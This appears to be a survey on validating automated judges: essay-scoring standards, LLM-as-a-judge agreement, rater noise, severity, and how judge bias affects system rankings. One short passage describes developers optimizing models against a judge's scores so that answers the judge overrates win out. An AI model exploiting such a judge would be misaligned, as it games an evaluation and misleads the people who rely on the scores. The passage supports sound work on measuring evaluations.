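Automated essay scoring is the closest precedent for today's AI judges, because testing organisations have long used programs to mark essays that human raters would otherwise mark. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) set out how to validate such programs for high-stakes tests. All three worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the TOEFL and GRE. They wanted evidence that a program suits the test's purpose, agrees with human raters, gives scores that relate as expected to other measures of the same ability, works across tasks and is fair to different groups.

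The framework sets numerical limits for agreement. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the three overall limits as widely used. The framework's limit for subgroups, such as people with the same first language, is stricter. The standardized mean difference in the table is the program's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

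| Measure | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa or correlation | At least 0.70 | 0.70² is 0.49, so the program accounts for about half the variance in human scores |
| Drop from the agreement between two human raters | Less than 0.10 | A program can reach 0.70 and still agree with raters much less than they agree with one another |
| Standardized mean difference overall | Less than 0.15 | The program's scores should have nearly the same average as human scores |
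| Standardized mean difference in a subgroup | Less than 0.10 | Generosity to one group can cancel severity to another in the overall average |

The lenient judge in the running example fails these tests. Its kappas are all below 0.50, and weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa when there are only two labels. The table treats each system as a subgroup and divides by the standard deviation of the human labels.

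| System | Standardized mean difference | After subtracting 19.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | +0.19 |
| B | +0.47 | +0.06 |
| C | +0.36 | −0.07 |
| D | +0.26 | −0.23 |

Yet this judge ranks the four systems perfectly. The ETS limits are for scores that affect individual test takers, so a team that applies them when it only wants to rank systems could reject a useful judge.

The last column shows why the subgroup limit is necessary. Subtracting 19.7 points from every pass rate makes the overall difference zero, but the judge still overrates A by 9.3 points and underrates D by the same amount. D's adjusted pass rate of 70.7% would now fail a 75% standard, although people would pass 80% of its answers. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends calculating correlations and standardized mean differences separately for each group of students.

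Later research has found several weaknesses in these standards. One is that kappa depends on the human raters' consistency as well as the program's accuracy. Casabianca and colleagues, also at ETS, studied a statistic that corrects for this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). If M is the program's score and T is the average score that an unlimited number of raters would give,

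PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / var(T)

A perfect program has a PRMSE of 1, and one that gives every answer the average human score has a PRMSE of 0. For one writing question, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.82, so even a perfect program's correlation with a single rater would be only about 0.91. The actual program had a PRMSE of 0.986. Errors in level also lower the PRMSE. For the lenient judge's four pass rates, it is 1 − 436.1/125 = −2.5, so guessing 65% for every system would be much more accurate than using the judge's rates.

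Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the program's scores and the human scores have the same spread, a kappa of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72, and even if the spreads differ greatly, the PRMSE could not be much below 0.4. The researchers may have calculated the statistics from different samples, or from rounded and unrounded scores, so the example is weak evidence against using kappa.

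The limits also don't depend on the cut score. If total scores on a licensing exam were normally distributed and the cut score was at the average, a program that raised everyone's total score by 0.15 standard deviations would raise the pass rate from 50% to about 56%, which would be a serious error.

A more basic criticism concerns what the human scores measure. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) criticizes a well-known 2012 study that claimed programs scored essays as accurately as human readers. The study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, he argues, and half of its samples were short one-paragraph responses. A program may also reach the same marks as human raters for different reasons. Barkaoui and Woodworth note that it can use different criteria or weight the same criteria differently.

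Testers also cannot assume that a program will do well wherever people find scoring easy. Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored short answers by schoolchildren. How difficult human experts found a scoring task had no observed effect on the models' performance, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for models. Validation on one question is therefore weak evidence about another. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* objects that validating each question separately makes every question "its own research project", which testing budgets rarely allow.

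### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement, and *validity* is how well the evidence supports the intended interpretation of it. Generalizability theory mainly concerns reliability. It treats a person's average over all acceptable raters as the correct score, so if all those raters are too generous, that does not count as error. Collecting the lenient judge's verdicts ten times would not reveal its leniency either.

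Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show this with real judges. They had 21 language models choose the better of two answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in total. For 16 of the models, they repeated the comparisons three to five times and measured how consistent the verdicts were. They also showed each pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first.

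Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human preferences, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But it also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192. The first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time, whereas it would win 50% of the time if the judge had no position bias and gave no ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

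Consistency and bias are separate properties, so this is not the paradox that Norman and colleagues call it. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent despite its position bias. High consistency does not imply bias either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and a position bias of only 0.038. High consistency was expected because all the models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output.

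The bias did not show up in agreement with people either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.437 with the human preferences, almost the same as the 0.447 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose position bias was 0.002. Position bias may have little effect on a ranking if every system's answers appear first equally often, but it can still decide individual comparisons.

A judge can also be valid for one purpose and not another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge recognises the objectively better answer.

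The study's main result about kappa calls for more caution. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement among three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie). But if the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be only one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.511. The treatment of ties probably explains much of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

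Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge should report kappa, swap the order of answers, repeat the judgments at least three times and use at least two different benchmarks. They also suggest a maximum position bias of 0.10 for highly consistent judges. This limit is generous, since a judge could choose the first answer almost 60% of the time and still meet it.

### Limits of the comparison with AI evaluation

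Educational tests usually have thousands of test takers, while an AI evaluation may compare only a few systems. Both of Brennan's coefficients require an estimate of how much the people or systems really differ. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 4% of the variance with 1,000 people and about 82% with four systems. Testing more answers from each system doesn't fix this. The systems also aren't a random sample from a stable population, because developers build new ones partly in response to earlier results.

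AI evaluations have many more questions than a writing test, which changes the main source of error. If Brennan's test had 300 prompts instead of three, about 97% of the absolute error would come from the two raters. Adding prompts would then barely reduce the error, and the tester would need more raters or better ones. A team with a single automated judge can't estimate the error from its judge without human labels or other judges.

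AI developers can also optimize a system against its judge far more thoroughly than a student can prepare for an essay-scoring program. A student may learn that long essays get higher marks, but sees only a few marks before the exam. A developer can train a model on millions of the judge's scores, or try many versions and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods favour answers that the judge overrates, which may have been rare when people checked the judge's accuracy.

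## What should a judge agree with when people disagree?

Absolute agreement can only be measured against a human value. In the running example, people would pass 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the answers from systems A, B, C and D. In practice, such figures come from a *human panel*, the particular raters that a team recruited and instructed. Another panel might have passed 40, 50, 60 and 70%.

### How raters differ

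The simplest way people differ as judges is in severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), six professional translators marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, giving five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The most severe translator gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. They worked on overlapping but not identical sets of documents, which may explain a little of the gap.

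Raters also differ in what they value. Of the six translators who did the same job for English to German, one marked relatively few accuracy errors but many cases of awkward style, while another hardly used the style category.

A third difference is how raters use the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate it from severity with a Rasch model, a type of statistical model from educational testing. Their data are ratings of social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, such as whether a comment insults people or calls for genocide. If pₖ is the probability that rater j gives comment n response k on question i, the model is

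log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is how hateful the comment is, δᵢ is how much hatefulness the question requires, αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra step needed to move from response k − 1 to response k. In this model, a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to ratings from nine language models, the comments ranked in nearly the same order as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But all nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. The difference also varied by question, so no single adjustment for severity would make their ratings match the human ones. After allowing for overall severity, the models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but generally rated comments as dehumanising people or calling for violence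 less readily.

### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Raters with identical standards would still make random errors, and these limit how well any judge can correlate with them. Let T be the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give an item, and Y the average from the actual panel. The panel's reliability R is the share of the variance in Y that comes from T. A perfect judge would report T. If the raters' errors are independent of T and of one another, the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T, so

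correlation of T and Y = var(T) / √[var(T) · var(Y)] = √R

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies this to ASAP, a public collection of school essays with two human scores each. For the first essay question, a single rater has a reliability of 0.72, so the average of two raters has a reliability of 2 × 0.72/(1 + 0.72) = 0.84. The square root of that, 0.915, is the highest correlation with the two-rater average that even a perfect program could be expected to reach.

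Uto also calculates what a program would achieve if its errors were as large as one human rater's. This is √(R₁ · R), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rater, and it comes to 0.78 for the same essays. The two raters' agreement with each other is lower, at 0.72, because both sets of scores contain a single person's errors. A program can therefore exceed human–human agreement, although researchers have often treated that as the upper limit. A standard program that uses BERT, an older language model, reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on these essays, which is above the level of one human rater but well below the ceiling.

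The gap between matching one rater and matching the panel's average grows with the size of the panel. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings from 80 people. Their average has a reliability of 0.979, which limits a judge's correlation with it to 0.99. One trained rater's correlation with that average was 0.62, so a judge with a correlation of 0.70 would be a good replacement for one rater but a poor one for the panel.

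Some items are also harder to rate consistently than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from how much each item's ratings vary, without assuming that this variation is equal across items. On a set of speech recordings, the ceiling was 0.954 and an automated quality model's correlation was 0.873. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the ceiling fell to 0.701 and the model's correlation to 0.392. Rater noise explains some of the drop in the model's correlation, but most of it was due to the model itself, which went from 92% of the ceiling to 56%.

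These ceilings allow only for errors that differ from rater to rater, not for a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### One judge and two panels

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, scored every summary. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared both panels with one judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. The ranges in the table cover four qualities: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

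| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Reliability of the panel's average (coherence) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ceiling for a perfect judge (coherence) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Share of variance that lies between systems | 18 to 34% | about 1% |

Rater noise can't explain why the judge agrees more with experts than with crowdworkers. Dividing the judge's correlations for coherence by their ceilings raises the correlation with experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves the one with crowdworkers at 0.03. A weak judge can't explain it either, because the experts' own average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Across six sizes of the same model, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the one with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

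A team that had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have rejected this judge, and the panel's high reliability would not have revealed a problem. The problem is easier to see in the last row of the table. Random labels would put about 0.9% of the variance between the 16 systems, so the crowdworkers' ratings did not distinguish the systems at all and can't validate a judge meant to rank them.

It is unclear what the crowdworkers did measure. Narayanan points out that their scores varied with the source article, but the article accounts for only 11 to 16% of the variance. A reliability of 0.83 implies that they agreed on far more than that. One possible explanation is that someone mistakenly attached their ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The ratings would then still agree with one another, but they would show no differences between systems and almost no relation to the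 experts' scores. Narayanan's checks on the data would not have detected this. The dataset's creators also found almost no correlation between the panels, so any such error would probably have been in the original release.

The experts also rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that expertise caused the gap.

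Machine translation researchers had met the same problem five years earlier. Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to re-evaluate translations from WMT, an annual competition, and the order of the systems changed substantially. WMT's raters had ranked one human translation into English last of the nine they scored, while the professionals ranked it second of ten. The two evaluations also used different rating methods, and WMT's English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, so the comparison was not purely between experts and crowdworkers.

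In a cleaner comparison from the same study, Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The last row shows the values of Kendall's tau calculated from the published ranks of the ten systems, which included human translators.

| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' averages for the systems | 4.85 to 5.31 | 4.83 to 5.11 |
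| Professionals' averages for the systems | 3.32 to 5.16 | 3.89 to 4.34 |
| Kendall's tau between the two panels | 0.87 | 0.22 |

For English to German, the two panels ranked the systems in nearly the same order. But the professionals scored the worst system 1.5 points lower than the crowdworkers did, and their gap between the best and worst systems was four times as wide. A judge that matched one panel's scores exactly would have been far from the other's, both in the level of the scores and in the differences between systems. For Chinese to English, the panels also disagreed about the order. Part of that disagreement may be chance, because the crowdworkers' averages were very close together and were based on one rating per segment, while the professionals' were based on three.

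### When a judge seems to agree better than people do

Disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers usually measure how well the judge agrees with a *pooled label*, the average or median of several ratings, and compare that with how well individual raters agree with one another. The pooled label contains less noise than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with.

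He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by giving humans the same kind of target, comparing each rater with the median of the others. One of their three datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for any number of raters. Messages count as contested if their ratings were at least two points apart on a scale of 0 to 4.

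| | All 400 messages | 200 contested messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the median of six raters | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| The raters and one another | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One rater and the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

In the matched comparison in the third row, GPT-4 is slightly worse than people overall, and its lead on contested messages is small enough to be chance. The unmatched comparisons in the first two rows make it look better than people, especially on contested messages.

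Selecting contested items also makes it misleading to compare a new rater with the original ones. If a researcher picks items because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will necessarily show poor agreement. A new rater's scores played no part in the selection and will often fall between theirs. In another of the datasets, three people rated how adequately short summaries described pieces of code. On the summaries that all three scored differently, their agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 for Python code and 0.45 for Java.

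To test whether the judge's lead was meaningful, He and colleagues used a human rater as the judge. They set aside one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the one set aside with those two. That rater led by 0.39 for Python and 0.48 for Java, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.30 and 0.26 on the same summaries. By this measure, an ordinary rater would appear to exceed human performance by more than the model did.

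Across all items, humans agreed with the pooled labels more closely than the original studies' best judges did on every criterion in the three datasets, although their lead on code readability could be due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges. He et al. advise keeping human review for contested items.

### Items with several defensible ratings

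Some items have more than one defensible rating, so more raters or better training would not settle every disagreement. For example, a comment may be toxic if the writer meant it and harmless if it was a joke between friends. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters who see both readings must still choose one label.

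Suppose 30 of 100 raters label a comment toxic and 70 label it harmless. If none of the 70 would accept "toxic" as a defensible label, then 30 raters consider it defensible. If 21 of the 70 would accept it, then 51 do. A moderator who removes every comment that at least half the raters consider defensible to call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. The moderator can't determine which case applies from the labels alone, because they are the same in both.

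Like human raters, judges must sometimes choose one label when several are reasonable, and they choose in different ways. Guerdan and colleagues asked language models both for a single label and for every reasonable label. When a model gave a summary a negative label for fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Two judges could therefore accept the same labels for a summary but choose different ones, and the judge whose way of choosing happened to match the human raters' would seem more accurate.

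The choice between single labels and all defensible labels can change which judge a team selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most with people's single labels, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the comparison used all defensible labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions about which comments to remove.

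The human data in that comparison were partly hypothetical. Existing datasets contained only single labels, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people would have accepted a second label, using the range they had measured in the models. The result shows that the choice of judge can depend heavily on how often raters would accept a second label, which the datasets did not measure. It is weak evidence that Mistral Small was the better moderator.

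One remedy is to tell raters what to do when two labels are reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option for those cases. Another is to have raters mark every label they would accept. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for the whole dataset.

### Is the human level arbitrary?

If severity varies so much between raters, perhaps the level of a judge's scores can't be right or wrong, and researchers should validate only how it ranks items. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) takes roughly this position. It prefers rank correlations for validating judges because multi-rater reliability indices assume that raters are interchangeable and use the scale in the same way.

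Some evidence supports this view. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored a language model's legal reasoning under three experimental settings. Their scores on the five-point scale depended partly on who was rating, with an alpha of only 0.09 for comprehensiveness, but all three ranked the settings in the same order. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of writing assessment that found both people and language models more reliable for relative decisions than for absolute ones. The writing study's result is less informative than it sounds, because absolute error always includes relative error. It would be more useful to know how large the extra error is and whether training can reduce it.

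Validating only rank order still requires choosing a panel, because a rank correlation with "human judgment" depends on whose judgment it was. The experts and crowdworkers in SummEval differed in more than the level of their scores, and the two panels for Chinese to English ranked the systems differently.

Levels are also less arbitrary when raters share a written standard, examples of work at each score, and training. In SummEval, the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. Some of that rise may be conformity, and agreement on new summaries would be a better test. Essay scoring offers stronger evidence. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 11 language models scored 1,400 ASAP essays on four questions. The two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the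 most lenient and most severe models was 15 to 33%.

This comparison somewhat overstates how closely human raters agree in severity. As Uto observes, the same two people are unlikely to have scored all those essays, so "rater 1" and "rater 2" are probably averages over many people whose differences in severity cancel out. Individual raters may have differed much more, as Freitag's professional translators did despite their training. But validation only requires the average severity of a trained group to stay the same, even if individual raters differ, and the ASAP scores suggest this is achievable.

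The order-only position is weakest when someone must apply a threshold. Sunkavalli also had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After a correction for its average severity, based on 100 essays with human scores, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Some of the remaining errors are probably in the human scores, because the dataset has only one human score per essay and does not identify the raters.

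A team that sets a pass mark of 75% good answers has to decide what level of quality counts as "good". That level is a choice, and someone stricter could reasonably choose a different one. Once the team has chosen it and written it down, a judge can be right or wrong about whether an answer meets it.

The running example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a stricter panel fails every answer the first panel fails, plus another 10 in every 100 from each system. The lenient judge's verdicts stay the same, and it passes those extra answers at the same rate as the other answers the first panel passed.

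| System | First panel passes | Stricter panel passes | Judge passes | Specificity, first panel | Specificity, stricter panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 79.0% | 0.400 | 0.337 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 82.8% | 0.400 | 0.324 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.400 | 0.305 |
| D | 80% | 70% | 90.4% | 0.400 | 0.273 |

The judge still ranks the systems perfectly, but D no longer meets the 75% standard. The judge's specificity has also fallen. Against the first panel, the judge made errors at the same rate for every system, but against the second, its specificity is lowest for D, the best system. The judge passes nearly all of the 10 newly failed answers, and these make up a larger share of D's bad answers because D has the fewest.

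## How can a judge be wrong about answers and right about systems?

The lenient judge disagrees with people on 22% of the answers from systems A, B, C and D, yet it ranks the systems perfectly. Another judge could agree with people on 97% of the answers and still get the ranking wrong. The ranking depends on both how many errors a judge makes and how those errors are distributed across the systems.

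### Bias and noise

Suppose people would give answer i from system s the score xₛᵢ. The judge's score for the same answer is

yₛᵢ = xₛᵢ + b + dₛ + eₛᵢ

Here b is the *uniform bias*, the part of the judge's error that is the same for every system. The *system-dependent bias* dₛ is how much more generous the judge is to system s than to the average system. The *noise* eₛᵢ is the part of the error that varies from answer to answer and averages to zero for each system over many answers.

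A system's overall score is the average of its scores on n answers. If the errors are independent, the noise in that average is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers halves the noise. Averaging doesn't change b or dₛ, because they are the same for every answer from that system.

Subtracting one system's average from another's removes b as well. If X and Y are the average human and judge scores, and there are enough answers to ignore the noise,

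Y_B − Y_A = (X_B − X_A) + (d_B − d_A)

If people consider B better than A, the judge agrees only when

X_B − X_A > d_A − d_B

Any extra generosity towards the worse system must therefore be smaller than the true gap between the two. The lenient judge meets this condition for every pair of systems:

| System | People would pass | Uniform bias | System-dependent bias | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
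| A | 50% | +19.7 | +9.3 | 79.0% |
| B | 60% | +19.7 | +3.1 | 82.8% |
| C | 70% | +19.7 | −3.1 | 86.6% |
| D | 80% | +19.7 | −9.3 | 90.4% |

Between systems adjacent in the ranking, the judge's errors reduce the gap by 6.2 points in favour of the worse system. The true gap is 10 points, so the judge still scores the better system 3.8 points higher and ranks the two correctly.

This judge's error rates are the same for every system. For any such pass/fail judge, the difference in bias between two systems is (1 − J) times the true gap between them. If J is above zero, the difference in bias is smaller than the gap, so the judge will rank the systems correctly in the long run, however lenient it is.

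### How many answers a noisy judge needs

The long run can be expensive. If A and B each supply n answers, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is

√[(0.790 × 0.210 + 0.828 × 0.172)/n] = 0.555/√n

With about 850 answers per system, the expected gap of 3.8 points equals two standard errors, and the judge would put B first about 98% of the time. Even a perfect judge would need about 200, because a small sample may happen to contain unusually good or bad answers.

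The lenient judge needs more answers because it shrinks the gap between the two systems. Its verdicts vary less than a perfect judge's, since it passes almost everything, but this only partly offsets the smaller gap. With 200 answers per system, this judge would put A ahead of B about one time in six.

These figures apply when the two systems answer different questions. Teams usually give both systems the same questions, and comparing the answers question by question can reduce the number of questions needed.

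### When the errors favour one system

Now suppose system A has a long, confident style that makes its bad answers hard for the judge to recognise, so the judge's specificity on A falls from 0.40 to 0.10. Of 100 answers from A, the judge passes 49 of the 50 good ones and 45 of the 50 bad ones. A's pass rate rises to 94%, so it ranks first even though it is the worst system.

The judge now overstates A by 44 points and D by 10.4. The difference of 33.6 points is larger than the true gap of 30, so the judge wrongly ranks A above D. More answers would make this wrong ranking look more certain. With 850 answers per system, A would lead D by nearly three standard errors. A much smaller change, to a specificity of 0.32 on A's answers, could put A ahead of B.

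In the reverse case, a judge makes few errors, but all of them favour one system. Suppose it agrees with people about every answer from A, B and D, but wrongly passes 12 of every 100 answers from C.

| | People | Lenient judge | Lenient judge misled by A's style | Accurate judge that favours C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 82% |
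| D | 80% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 80% |
| Agreement with people on answers | | 78% | 74% | 97% |
| Kendall's tau | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

A team that chose its judge by agreement on single answers would choose the last judge and conclude that C is better than D. The first two judges differ by only four percentage points in agreement, but one ranks the systems in the same order as humans do, and the other's ranking has no correlation with the human ranking.

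### Assessors who disagreed about documents

Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, recounts how the first recorded test of search systems, in the 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant to the search requests. Even after they reconsidered each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 31%. Later tests avoided the dispute by using a single assessor for each request, which left open whether another assessor's judgments would have made a different system win.

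*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) answers this question with data from TREC, an annual competition organised by the US standards agency NIST. TREC gives search systems higher scores for placing relevant documents nearer the top of their results. For each of 49 search topics, two more assessors judged up to 200 documents that the original assessor had marked relevant and 200 marked irrelevant. In a second study, a group at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for another 50 topics. Overlap between assessors is the number of documents they all marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant. It averaged 30% in the first study and 33% in the second.

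The rankings of 33 systems in the first study and 74 in the second nevertheless changed little. NIST's summary slide, *Consistency*, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of judgments, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed order. Rankings were also stable when assessors marked short answers to questions instead of documents, with an average tau of 0.96 in NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*.

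*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates how much the assessors in the first study would have agreed across all the documents, since the sample contained an unusually large share of relevant ones. The original assessor and one of the new ones agreed on 91% of documents, but mainly because nearly all the documents were irrelevant. The new assessor confirmed only about half of those the original had marked relevant.

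The rankings stayed largely the same, probably because most disagreements about single documents were noise, which averaging over topics reduced. A stricter assessor also lowers every system's score, and much of that effect cancels when systems are compared.

A simulation in the 2012 paper shows why the pattern of errors matters. The researchers created artificial assessors by changing some of the original judgments. In one version, every relevant document was equally likely to be relabeled irrelevant, and every irrelevant one equally likely to be relabeled relevant. In the other, the chance also depended on how highly the systems had ranked the document. The second version reproduced the systems' absolute scores more accurately but gave less stable rankings of them. The researchers suspect that it introduced a system-dependent bias by favoring systems that retrieve similar documents.

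Saracevic's review lists several exceptions to the stability of rankings. One early study found no noticeable difference between sets of judgments when it averaged over 100 queries, but many differences on individual queries, where there is little averaging to reduce the noise. Another study compared only two search techniques on seven queries, and the sets of judgments did not all rank them the same way. In a later TREC experiment by Voorhees, the systems best at finding highly relevant documents were not those best at finding relevant documents in general. Collecting more judgments would not remove that difference, because the two standards favor different systems.

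The 2012 paper also warns about searches that involve a lot of human work. In TREC's legal track, correcting the assessors' errors greatly changed the relative scores. The people who carry out such a search have their own idea of what is relevant, so their result depends on whether the assessor shares it.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's test on a newer TREC collection with 43 short queries, four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers made the new judgments, with two judging each query. The two often read a query differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other imagined a medical reader who needed specific types. Overlap was only 0.15, but the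 new system rankings still had a tau of about 0.90 with the original ranking.

That figure comes from random mixtures of the old and new judgments, which are bound to resemble the original to some extent. With the new assessors alone, tau was 0.88, so the mixing made little difference.

Most systems scored lower under the new judgments, and some also changed rank. Systems that used a large language model to order the results, or learned from one that did, were the least stable. Some of them often swapped places with other neural systems even when the average gap between the two was large. Noise alone would mainly affect small gaps, so the assessors' standards probably favoured one kind of system over the other. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same official judgments have fitted some systems to one group's idea of relevance.

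### Weak judges with useful rankings

Voorhees's studies replaced one set of people with another. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with automated judges. The models are now old, but the study is a clear early example because its task left people little room to disagree. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 automated judges marked the answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. Individual people agreed almost perfectly with the majority verdict, with a Scott's pi of 0.96 (a chance-corrected measure much like Cohen's kappa).

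The best judge, Llama 3 70B, had a pi of 0.88. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had 0.66, and a simple program that checked whether the answer contained the reference text had 0.64. Yet the rankings from these two weak judges had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's and better than those of the strongest Llama judges. These small differences in correlation mean little, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine systems is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.98.

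Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but keeps the class in the right order. Most of the language-model judges were in fact lenient. To measure this, the researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise passes the answer with probability P₊. A system with a share θ of correct answers then has a pass rate of

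p = P_c·θ + (1 − P_c)·P₊

This is the same straight line as in the running example, with P_c in place of J. Mistral 7B had a P_c of 0.70 and a P₊ of 0.87, so it would score a system with 50% correct answers at 61% and shrink a true gap of 10 points to 7. Llama 3 70B, with values of 0.87 and 0.90, would score the same system at 55% and shrink the gap to 8.7 points. If each judge's values were the same for all nine systems, both judges would rank the systems perfectly, but only Llama's scores would be close to the human scores.

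Even the best judges' scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Some judges with high raw agreement were off by 10 to 20 points, which can happen when nearly all the disagreements go in the same direction.

The nine systems were easier to rank because they ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, though most judges still had trouble ordering the weaker ones. It also helped that the prompts asked for short answers. A text search would be a much worse judge if one system listed several possible answers to every question, because it would mark that system correct whenever any of them was right.

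### Forty-eight judges and 63 systems

*JuStRank* tests the same question with more systems and with open-ended tasks. Gera and colleagues collected answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions. As judges, they used eight reward models and ten language models, and they gave each language model four prompts. One prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100, and another asked for a label from "very bad" to "very good". A third asked whether the answer was good, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the score. The fourth asked for a comparison with an answer from an older version of GPT-4. The human ranking came from 300,000 votes on Chatbot Arena and covered 59 of the systems.

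The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it put about one pair in 12 in the wrong order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The prompt could matter as much as the model. Mistral Large had a tau of 0.81 with the labels but only 0.37 with the probability of "yes". Such judges generally gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and Mistral Large probably did too, so tiny differences would have decided which of two answers won. Averaging the same probabilities instead of counting wins raised tau to 0.73.

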